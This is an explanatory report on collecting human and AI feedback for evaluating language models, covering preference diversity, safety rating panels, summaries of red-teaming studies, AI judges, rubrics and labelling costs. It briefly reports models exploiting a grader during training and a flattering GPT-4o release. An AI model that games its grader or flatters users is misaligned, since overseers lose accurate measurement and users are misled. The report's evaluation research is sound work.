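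Participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at between 86 and 89 on average, each with a standard deviation of about 15. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. So they largely agreed that an assistant should be accurate but differed widely on whether it should share their values.

Participants also differed in which models they preferred. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than in the overall ranking of 21 models, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings. In the representative US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared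 with three others, so most people would have preferred a different model whichever one a developer chose.

Kirk and colleagues then tested how much it matters who chooses a model. They drew groups of participants at random, let each group pick its favourite model, and looked at how other people had rated that model. Small groups were more likely to pick a model that others disliked. Models chosen by groups of 100 American men served the population less well than models chosen by representative groups of 100 Americans. Models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better than those chosen by representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white, so judging by average satisfaction alone would favour the all-white groups.

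A larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), found wide variation within countries. The project, led by Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each national sample to the population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among answers that leaned towards tradition or secular reasoning, or towards security or self-expression. Preferences in every country centred on balanced answers, but a substantial share of people clearly favoured each of these leanings. The researchers wrote the answers to differ in these ways, so everyday answers might divide people less.

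The 21 language models they tested varied far less. Their English answers almost always leaned secular and towards self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four candidate answers in the usual way, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Recruiting more people can't solve this problem, because a religious participant can't choose an answer that isn't on the list. Zhang and colleagues instead told a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the figure to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. In one of their examples, a user is struggling with a loss, and some people would offer comfort through faith while others would offer a secular reminder that healing takes time. The hospital therefore needs to show bereaved relatives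 both kinds of reply before it can learn anything about tone from their choices.

Judgements of safety also vary. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports how 123 people in the United States rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing 19 raters for careless work left 104 ratings of each conversation, while most projects collect three to five. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe", and the rest were "unsure".

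So many ratings make it possible to see what a small panel misses. Suppose 30% of the public would find an answer unsafe. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe only 22% of the time, so the answer would usually pass without any record that nearly a third of people object. To estimate the share $p$ who object, a team needs enough people to make the margin of error tolerable:

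$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points for a random sample of 104 people and about 19 for a subgroup of 23, the number of Black raters in the final pool. Even this unusually large study therefore provides little information about how one group sees one conversation, although comparisons across all 350 conversations are more precise.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd's majority label with that of Google's trust and safety experts. The two differed on 34% of conversations, with 30% called unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd. The experts also wrote the rating guidelines, so their labels partly reflect company policy, which is extension in Coyne's terms, and the gap doesn't by itself show that the crowd missed a lot of danger. The experts are probably right about a false medical claim, but on a joke about a politician,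 the gap may only show that Google is more cautious than the public.

### Mistakes that local people notice

Some cultural judgements have better and worse answers, but the knowledge needed to make them comes from living in a place. For *JuICE* (2026), researchers at the Korean university KAIST, Google and Indonesia's Universitas Gadjah Mada asked 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh to mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 answers. Two native speakers and two AI models independently marked each answer, which could be a story, a creative idea or everyday advice. The researchers kept only the 7,470 errors that every person who checked them agreed on.

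One story used the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. Another put a character from Bangladesh in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Neither detail is false, so a fact-checker would have no reason to flag it. Subtler errors like these made up about 47% of the errors that people found, compared with 24% and 39% of those the two AI models found.

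The researchers then tested ten AI judges on the finished dataset. The best overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged were real errors. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found. The six strongest judges were worse at noticing missing cultural context than any other type of error, finding between 19% and 31% of such cases.

*JuICE* supports asking local people, but it compares them with AI models and not with foreigners or professional editors, so it doesn't measure how much better they are than other human judges. The annotators came mainly from universities, and a farmer in Bangladesh might have marked different errors from a student in Dhaka. The annotators' local knowledge was a kind of expertise, since two people who knew the place could usually explain the mistake to each other. The number of people matters less for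 marking these errors than for measuring opinion.

### Can a paid crowd speak for the public?

Crowds of paid workers, however, are seldom representative either. A company that turns to them instead of its own staff could still get a narrow range of views, those of people who have time for online tasks. Kirk and colleagues admit that their participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. In an early safety project at Anthropic, 66% of the crowd workers who completed a survey had a college degree, about twice the national share.

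Better recruitment addresses part of the objection. Zhang and colleagues hired a polling company. Kirk and colleagues built samples of about 300 people to match the census in Britain and the United States, the only two countries where Prolific could do this. Kirk and colleagues' experiment, in which groups chose a model, also suggests that an imperfect mixture usually serves people better than a panel drawn from one group.

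How representative a panel must be also depends on its purpose. A panel meant to find harms that outsiders overlook needs variety more than correct proportions. If a community makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 20 people has a 36% chance of including none of its members. Deliberately recruiting two or three would make the panel less representative but more likely to notice a reply that offends that community. Barman, Lohse and de Regt add that people in different positions expose one another's blind spots, so variety can improve accuracy as well as fairness.

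These replies don't justify a claim to authority. A quota sample from Prolific may give good evidence of what the public thinks, but nobody asked the public whether those people could decide on its behalf. Kirk and colleagues call such participation "thin" because the people who give feedback don't usually share in the profits from it. A fair sample also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because people may prefer an assistant that harms them in the long run. The flattering version of GPT-4o showed this risk.

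The opposite objection is that background matters less than supporters of diverse panels assume. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) examined whether AI models' labels matched those of some demographic groups better than others. Even where the differences were statistically significant, the probability of agreement with any group was between 0.46 and 0.55, and the pattern varied between datasets. Task difficulty also significantly predicted agreement. This evidence is indirect because it compares people with models, but it fits the wide differences within countries that Zhang and colleagues found. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also warns against using group-level results to predict what an individual will value. The hospital should choose its categories to suit the question. For example, a panel balanced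 by age and gender could still include almost nobody who is religious, which would matter a good deal for a question about assisted dying.

### Who finds a system's failures?

The same choice arises when testing robustness through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teaming involves thinking of what to try and deciding whether the result counts as a failure, and the best person for one task may not be the best for the other.

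*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the early project at Anthropic, in which 324 crowd workers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from language models. About 50 workers made 80% of the attempts. In a sample of 1,000 attempts, the most common subjects included discrimination, hate speech, violence and bullying. Attempts to elicit lying, cheating and other non-violent misconduct succeeded relatively often, perhaps because such answers are subtler.

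The workers' data also had gaps. The researchers saw no attempts to misuse the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's own staff found types of failure that the data doesn't include. Payment by the task encouraged some workers to repeat one formula with small changes. When an answer concerned weapons or illegal drugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether the worker knew enough to judge how dangerous it was. They suggested bringing in specialist organisations for such subjects.

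OpenAI has recruited outside specialists since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) explains that the company chooses them according to the risks it expects. For GPT-4, it prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own; for the image generator DALL-E 3, it prioritised misinformation and bias. Scientists assessed how well the o1 models could plan biology experiments and handle laboratory safety questions, which ordinary crowd workers could hardly have done. Other discoveries needed less specialised knowledge. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, a problem any listener would have noticed.

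The OpenAI paper describes individual findings without success rates, so it can't show that specialists find more failures per hour than crowd workers. It does predict that people will need more knowledge to judge risks as models improve, in line with Vila Suero's first claim. After each round, OpenAI, rather than the specialists, decides which findings break its policies and whether it needs new policies.

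Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested a third arrangement. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. To keep testers from all choosing the same subjects, a program combined a rule to test with a use case and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. *STAR* assigned half the attempts concerning a group to members of that group. In a separate task, 286 participants judged the results. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those on public affairs, and members of the group concerned judged hate speech and stereotypes.

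Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics of these conversations with those in Anthropic's data, in attempts from a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, and in conversations that real users had reported for bad behaviour. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them into 20 clusters. The table combines some of the clusters.

| Subject | Anthropic's crowd workers | DEF CON | STAR's testers | Users' own reports |
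|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Racism, sexism and hate | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Medicine and wellbeing | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Personal data and passwords | 3% | 25% | under 1% | 3% |
| Everyday advice, software and images | 1% | 1% | 1% | 44% |

The figures measure what people talked about, whether or not the model failed. They mostly reflect the instructions, so STAR's 51% suggests that its method worked as planned. The last row is more worrying, because nearly half of what real users reported came from ordinary requests that none of the three groups of testers explored much. Part of the gap is technical, since STAR's testers couldn't upload files. Still, people told to attack a system seem to look for scandalous failures and overlook ordinary ones. The hospital would probably learn more about how its assistant fails grieving families from its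 own complaints log than from another round of hostile testing.

### Who decides that a failure has occurred?

Testers were no more successful at provoking failures when the conversation concerned their own group, but belonging to the group did help with judging. Members said that the model had broken a rule in 45% of conversations about their group. The paper gives two figures for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. The second is more plausible, because the same table puts outsiders at 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, compared with 50% and 44% for members. Only the gap on hate speech was statistically significant.

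A gap of six to nine points is modest, but the two groups also objected to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. Outsiders could learn from good examples to look for indirect references. But Weidinger and colleagues argue that affected people's views should also carry more weight because they are the ones harmed, and training outsiders does not address that argument.

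Neither project found strong agreement on what counts as a failure. At Anthropic, three reviewers re-rated 1,000 attempts. Kappa between them and the original worker was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Among STAR's judges, Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.50 on a four-point scale and 0.47 on a yes-or-no version. The projects used different models, rules and statistics, so we can't tell from these numbers whether matched judges agree more than crowd workers. Disagreement remained even with professional knowledge and shared background.

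Some of STAR's disagreements came from unclear rules. Judges differed on whether a stereotype in a fictional story broke a rule, and on whether to blame the model when a tester had manipulated it into a bad answer. Google DeepMind could settle both questions by writing clearer instructions, since they concern its own policy. Disagreements over whether a remark is demeaning are harder to resolve this way. When two judges' ratings were far apart, a third judge with the same kind of background read their reasons and added a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, so later users of the data can still see that someone objected.

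## Can AI models stretch expert judgement or replace it?

The contract assistant may write 1,000 drafts in a week when the company lawyer has time to read 50. A language model could help with the rest in several ways. It could grade every draft, once the team has checked its grades against hers. It could apply a rubric she wrote, or label the easy drafts and leave her the doubtful ones. It could also point out possible errors so an office manager can judge drafts without her. Each arrangement replaces some of her judgement with the model's.

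### An AI judge checked against experts

In the simplest arrangement, an expert labels a sample, the team adjusts an AI judge until its labels match the expert's well enough, and the judge labels everything else. The team can rewrite the judge's instructions, add some of the expert's labelled examples to its prompt, or fine-tune it on the expert's labels. Many teams only rewrite the instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges on medical tasks. Nearly all worked on the judge's prompt, but only 10 fine-tuned the judge and 8 calibrated it.

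An AI model that judges answers from instructions alone can fall short of experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of chatbot answers to 25 questions in their field, and had GPT-4 compare the same pairs. When told to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the experts' overall preferences 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Without that instruction, it agreed 64% and 60% of the time, so the gain in each field was equivalent to one question in 25.

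Some of the disagreements were about safety. The experts objected to misleading diet advice and to an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, but GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts preferred answers that a patient could easily absorb.

More recent judges often come closer. Thirteen studies in Li and colleagues' review reported a simple rate of agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%. Agreement was 89% for checking the facts in hospital summaries and 73% for rating mental health counselling. AI judges may also be a better substitute for an expert than lay people are. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two AI judges agreed with the average of two experts' ratings with kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53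 for the average lay rating.

The evidence from law is thinner. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), older open models assessed explanations for the outcomes of human rights cases. The models' agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, and the sample of 30 documents was too small to give reliable figures.

A model's rate of agreement with experts means little unless readers also know how often the experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people and GPT-5.5 compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts 68% of the time, the same rate as GPT-4 in dietetics, but the experts agreed with one another much less.

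| Task | AI judge agrees with an expert | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dietetics answers | 68% | 75% |
| Mental health answers | 64% | 72% |
| Research reports | 68% | 58% |

The choice of reference matters as much. One judge in Li and colleagues' review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. A judge that does well on ordinary inputs can also do poorly on unusual ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 if the researchers had altered the concepts. A lawyer who calibrates a judge on routine contracts therefore learns little about how it will handle unusual ones.

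### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace a human annotator. The procedure needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items.

Suppose three lawyers and an AI judge each pass or fail the same 100 drafts. The team picks one lawyer and checks, for each draft, whether that lawyer or the judge agrees more with the other two. Say the judge and that lawyer tie on 80 drafts, the judge does better on 8, and the lawyer does better on 12. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as the lawyer on 88% of drafts, and the lawyer does at least as well as the judge on 92%.

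The test then makes an allowance, $\varepsilon$, for the judge's lower cost. The judge beats the lawyer if

$$\rho_{judge} > \rho_{lawyer} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin, where each $\rho$ is one of those two shares. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With the experts' allowance, the judge's 0.88 has to exceed 0.72, and it does so convincingly (p is about 0.0003). With the crowd workers' allowance it has to exceed 0.82, and the margin is no longer significant (p is about 0.09). The team repeats this with each of the other lawyers set aside, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of them.

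A judge can therefore pass without matching an expert. The judge in this example agrees with the other lawyers slightly less than their colleague does, and it passes because of the allowance. If a wrong answer could cost the company a year's fees, the team could set the allowance at zero or require the judge to beat all three lawyers. The test also measures only agreement, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as the lawyers scores higher for making them.

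Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, but the results depended on what the model had to judge. On pictures of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour but had trouble with shape. On emotional support for queer teenagers, every model did well at judging sensitivity, but none passed on four of the ten qualities. Four labelled examples in the prompt improved nearly every judge. On one set of summaries that experts had rated, no model passed without examples and two passed with them. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it worse in 45% of cases.

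### Correcting the judge's count

Even a good judge gives a biased count of failures. Suppose it flags 20% of the assistant's drafts. On drafts that the lawyer has also labelled, it catches 90% of the true failures and clears 85% of the good drafts. If $\pi$ is the true failure rate, $c$ the share of failures caught and $s$ the share of good drafts cleared, the share flagged is $f = c\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

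$$\pi = \frac{f + s - 1}{c + s - 1} = \frac{0.20 + 0.85 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = 0.067$$

The true failure rate is about 7%, a third of the judge's 20%. Among 1,000 drafts, the judge flags 60 of the 67 bad ones and 140 of the 933 good ones.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, long before language models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about the judge. With $n$ drafts judged, and $m_{good}$ and $m_{bad}$ drafts labelled by the lawyer, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

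$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_{good}} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_{bad}}}{(c+s-1)^2}$$

If the judge has graded 1,000 drafts and the lawyer has labelled 100 good and 100 bad ones, the estimated failure rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 16%. The lawyer could cut the margin to about 3.5 points by labelling 200 drafts at random and counting the failures herself. She would also save time, because finding 100 bad drafts at this failure rate means reading about 1,500.

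The AI judge becomes worthwhile if it rarely flags good drafts. A judge that cleared 98% of them would match the lawyer's 3.5 points with the same 200 labels. A team can also reuse the labels, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this correction works for other models if the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4. On 164 pairs of points from scientific peer reviews, the model recognised 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct the model's count over 65,704 pairs.

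With a weak judge, $c + s - 1$ is close to zero and small errors in the estimates become very large. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports corrected accuracies above 100% in 30 of 35 cases, so it uses the raw figures instead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents handling customers' transactions. When such a judge flags nothing, the correction can't recover the true failure rate, which then has to come from human labels.

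### Rubrics that a model applies

With a rubric, the expert states her standards once and a model applies them to every draft. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual way to turn the result into a training reward:

$$r = \sum_{k} w_k s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the draft's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. In reinforcement learning, this total replaces a reward model's score.

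A rubric's weights can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. The lawyer's earlier rubric gives three points for the notice clause, two for the deadline and one for saying whom to ask. A draft that quotes the clause and names a colleague but gets the date wrong earns four points, while one that gives only the correct date earns two. If the lawyer were grading by hand, she would notice this and overrule her rubric, but an automatic grader applies the weights as written, so training would favour the wrong answer. She could prevent this by awarding points only to drafts with the correct date.

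A model can also misapply a sound rubric. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that mid-sized models often struggle with complex grading instructions, so it trains the grader first, using the median of several stronger models' scores as the right answer. Like a majority vote, the median keeps any mistake that most of the stronger models share.

Gains from training on expert rubrics can be modest. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small model on prompts that each had about seven expert-curated criteria. Its average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They used the same 81 prompts to pick the best of ten versions, so the real gain may be smaller. Scores on the training prompts peaked in the third pass through the data and then fell.

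Models can write rubrics, and they do it better with human help. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a medical training experiment, models trained on machine-written rubrics did better when the model writing the rubric had seen a reference answer. Rubrics with a broad range of criteria also beat those limited to essentials. *RUBAS* (2026), on AI agent safety, compared machine-written rubrics with one that people had revised. The revised rubric was generally stricter, which suggests that models write criteria that are too easy to satisfy. Otherwise the differences were small. GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from the human version by 0.115 on average, about as much as five of its rubrics differed from one another (0.120). For the contract assistant, the best use of the lawyer's time may be to write the correct answer and tighten a rubric that a model has drafted.

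### Learning from written comments

An expert's comments contain more information than her score. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how much a model could improve from a limited number of comments. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A copy of the model being trained graded the outputs. Periodically, an expert reviewed new outputs in detail, the researchers used the reviews to update the grader, and training continued.

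The expert was another language model. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the plans. Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 reviews, and Ye and Benton measured success as a share of the improvement from that training.

| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
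| A rubric based on the reviews | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the reviews | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubric helped the weaker model but not Haiku, whose grader did as well with its original instructions. Written comments were essential to fine-tuning. When the grader learned only from the expert's scores, the model in training began exploiting it within 200 steps of each update. Comments worked as well without scores as with them, so a lawyer who prefers explaining a fault to scoring it can give comments alone.

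Even with these savings, a lot of work remains. The lightest version of fine-tuning began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes a review, the first batch alone would take a lawyer 500 hours.

A human expert would probably also be harder to learn from. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores typically varied by only 4 or 5 points out of 100. Human experts often disagree with one another, as the researchers in *TASTE* did. Haiku and Opus also come from the same developer and may have similar standards. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their expert is a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice.

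### Sending the hard items to people

In routing, a model labels every item and people check the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding those labels without using the model's stated confidence.

GPT-4o first labels every preference comparison, and the researchers train a reward model on the labels. They then rank the comparisons by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. They keep the labels with strong support and, without asking anyone, reverse the ones the reward model contradicts most strongly. People label a batch of the next most doubtful comparisons. The researchers count each human label four times, leave out many of the uncertain comparisons that nobody has checked, train a new reward model, and repeat the process.

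Xu and colleagues tested this on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic and on a set of Reddit summaries. People labelled 6% of the comparisons in one dataset and 7% in the other, and GPT-4o's labels were the starting point for the rest. The researchers then trained language models on the labelled comparisons and measured how often the trained models beat the model they had started from.

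| Source of labels | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random items | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on selected items | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every item | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Selecting the items helped. In another run without human labels, the reward model's accuracy stayed at about 75% through five rounds of retraining. With selected human labels, it reached almost 88%.

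The 6–7% is a share of existing labels from public datasets, which the researchers revealed to the program a few at a time. The study did not compare experts with crowds, although data vendors have quoted the figure as if it did. Even 6% of Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons is nearly 10,000 labels.

The human labels were also unusually clean. Xu and colleagues considered many of the original labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on all of them, reversed the 25% (20% for the summaries) that conflicted with its predictions, and treated the revised labels as correct. This probably removed errors, because a language model trained on the revised labels did better. But it also made the labels easier for another reward model to predict. A lawyer's labels, if not revised this way, would still contain exceptions.

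Routing is weakest where the model is consistently wrong. If GPT-4o misreads every automatic renewal clause in the same way, the reward model learns the misreading as a rule. Those comparisons then look safe, so the lawyer never sees them. If GPT-4o happens to get one right, the method may even reverse the correct label. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the trusted region, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 40 items in the quarter of Anthropic's comparisons that they used. If renewal clauses made up 1% of the trusted items, a random sample of 40 would have a one-in-three chance of including any. A sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance, so the lawyer should spend part of her time on random drafts that the model rates as easy.

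### Helping non-experts judge

A model can also help non-experts judge. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues let people consult an unreliable AI assistant while they answered difficult exam questions and questions about long passages they had little time to read. People with the assistant did substantially better than people alone or the assistant alone.

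In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations. When Kenton and colleagues had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones that year, debate helped when the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate might therefore help someone who hasn't read a document much more than someone who has read it but doesn't understand it.

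Critiques are simpler, because a single model points out possible errors. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports. False reports are a serious problem for non-experts, who may not be able to recognise them. For *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had models mark and explain faults in texts such as translations and weather reports. The annotations were completely correct in only 49.5% of cases, or 56.5% for models that reason before answering. Qualified crowd workers did about as well, and newer models may do better.

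Seeing a model's judgement can also lead people to defer to it. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence in an AI-written answer. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked alone and 72% of the time when they could see its label first. The two conditions used different topics, which may explain some of the difference, and it's impossible to tell from agreement alone whether people corrected their own mistakes or adopted the model's.

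Another person carefully rechecked 537 of the disputed items to see who had been right. Where the original judges had worked alone, this person's label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original human label 31% of the time. The original judges had sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o may therefore have been the better judge for a task that mostly requires careful reading, and some deference to it would have done no harm.

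### When judge and judged share blind spots

Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed items to a second model, Llama 3.1. Where people had worked alone, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60, compared with 0.29 between GPT-4o and the person who rechecked the items. Both models labelled about half of all the disputed sentences partly supported, while the person labelled half of them fully supported. The models came from different companies but evidently shared a tendency to choose "partly supported". A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than a second lawyer's, though a panel of AI judges can still help, and panels were among the most accurate judges in Li and colleagues' review.

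Training makes shared blind spots worse because it removes the errors that the judge can detect. Suppose 100 of the assistant's 1,000 drafts are bad and the judge catches 90 of them. The team trains the assistant against this judge, which eliminates 80 of the 90 failures it catches and none of the 10 it misses. The judge catches 10 of the 20 bad drafts that remain, so its catch rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, although the judge hasn't changed. If it still clears 85% of good drafts, it now flags 15.7% of all drafts. Using the old 90% catch rate, the correction formula then gives a failure rate of about 1%, when the true rate is 2%.

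Ye and Benton observed the same process in their experiments. Graders agreed less with the expert as training went on, and agreement fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit. A team therefore needs fresh expert labels after every round of training, including labels on drafts that the judge has approved. It should also keep the judge it uses for evaluation separate from the one it trains against.

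People also share blind spots, such as the crowd workers' tendency to overrate confident answers. The lawyer may share some with her colleagues, but she is less likely to share the assistant's. The team can make the AI judge more independent by giving it information that the assistant didn't have. For example, the judge could use the card on which the lawyer writes the notice deadline for crowd workers. It could then catch a wrong deadline even if both models would have misread the renewal clause.

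## What does expert feedback cost?

Every arrangement so far, including the AI judge, needs some of the lawyer's time. An hour of it costs far more than an hour of a crowd worker's, but the price of a judgement the team can use also depends on how long the judgement takes, how many people have to make it and how much of the work the team throws away.

### What platforms pay

For two decades, Mechanical Turk was the cheapest well-known source of judgements, typically paying a few cents per task, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026). Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026, but cheap crowd work continues on competing platforms, where many of its workers had already moved.

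Most pay figures for professionals come from job adverts. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) collects adverts from dozens of platforms. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟* give examples of pay at the top of the market.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Source, all 2026 |
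|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 12–25 | Mercor, in Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's summary of job sites, in Dagens PS |
| Median advert, all kinds of work | 50 | AITraining.jobs |
| Lawyers on Mercor | 60–150 | Adverts, in Dagens PS |
| Doctors on Mercor | 110–250 | Adverts, in Dagens PS |
| Management consultants and investment bankers on Surge AI | 300–500 | Adverts, in Al Bayan |
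| Civil rights attorneys | 400 | Adverts, in PYMNTS |

Advertised pay can be higher than what workers earn. Dagens PS describes a company that offered Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as €3. Even Mercor's average pay is uncertain, because the company and its chief executive have given figures of $105, $111 and about $125.

Pay depends almost as much on the platform as on the profession. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median advert for medicine and nursing in early December 2026 offered $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. For law, the medians ranged from $20 to $141 across platforms. Some platforms hire in poorer countries, which explains part of the spread, but large gaps remain among jobs open to US residents, so a higher rate is weak evidence of a better judge.

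Companies also have to compete with what professionals could earn elsewhere. One doctor told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly rate matched his medical salary. A school social worker in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* earns as much from 20 hours of AI training as from 40 hours at her main job. Companies may therefore find social workers much easier to recruit than doctors.

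### What half a million dollars buys

Developers usually buy preference comparisons through a contract with a vendor. Lambert describes a typical small contract, which costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks to agree on what a good label looks like, so the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model.

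If the six batches were the same size and the team discarded the first two, each judgement it kept would cost 50% more than the contract price implied. Data can also be wasted for reasons unrelated to the judges. A team without a working training pipeline can't tell the vendor what to change, so deliveries continue before the team knows whether the data helps. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

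New customers face other difficulties. Vendors discount the first batches to win repeat business, but they favour large accounts and well-known customers, and they book experts in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Vendors also advertise prices per label. A buyer can't compare these prices without knowing the time allowed, the number of readers and the share of labels rejected, so they are best treated as marketing. Better figures exist for reinforcement learning environments, a newer product that simulates software or workplaces. A model practises tasks in the simulation, and an automatic grader scores it. In interviews with 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers, Barber and Denain heard repeatedly that one task costs between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price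 by four or five.

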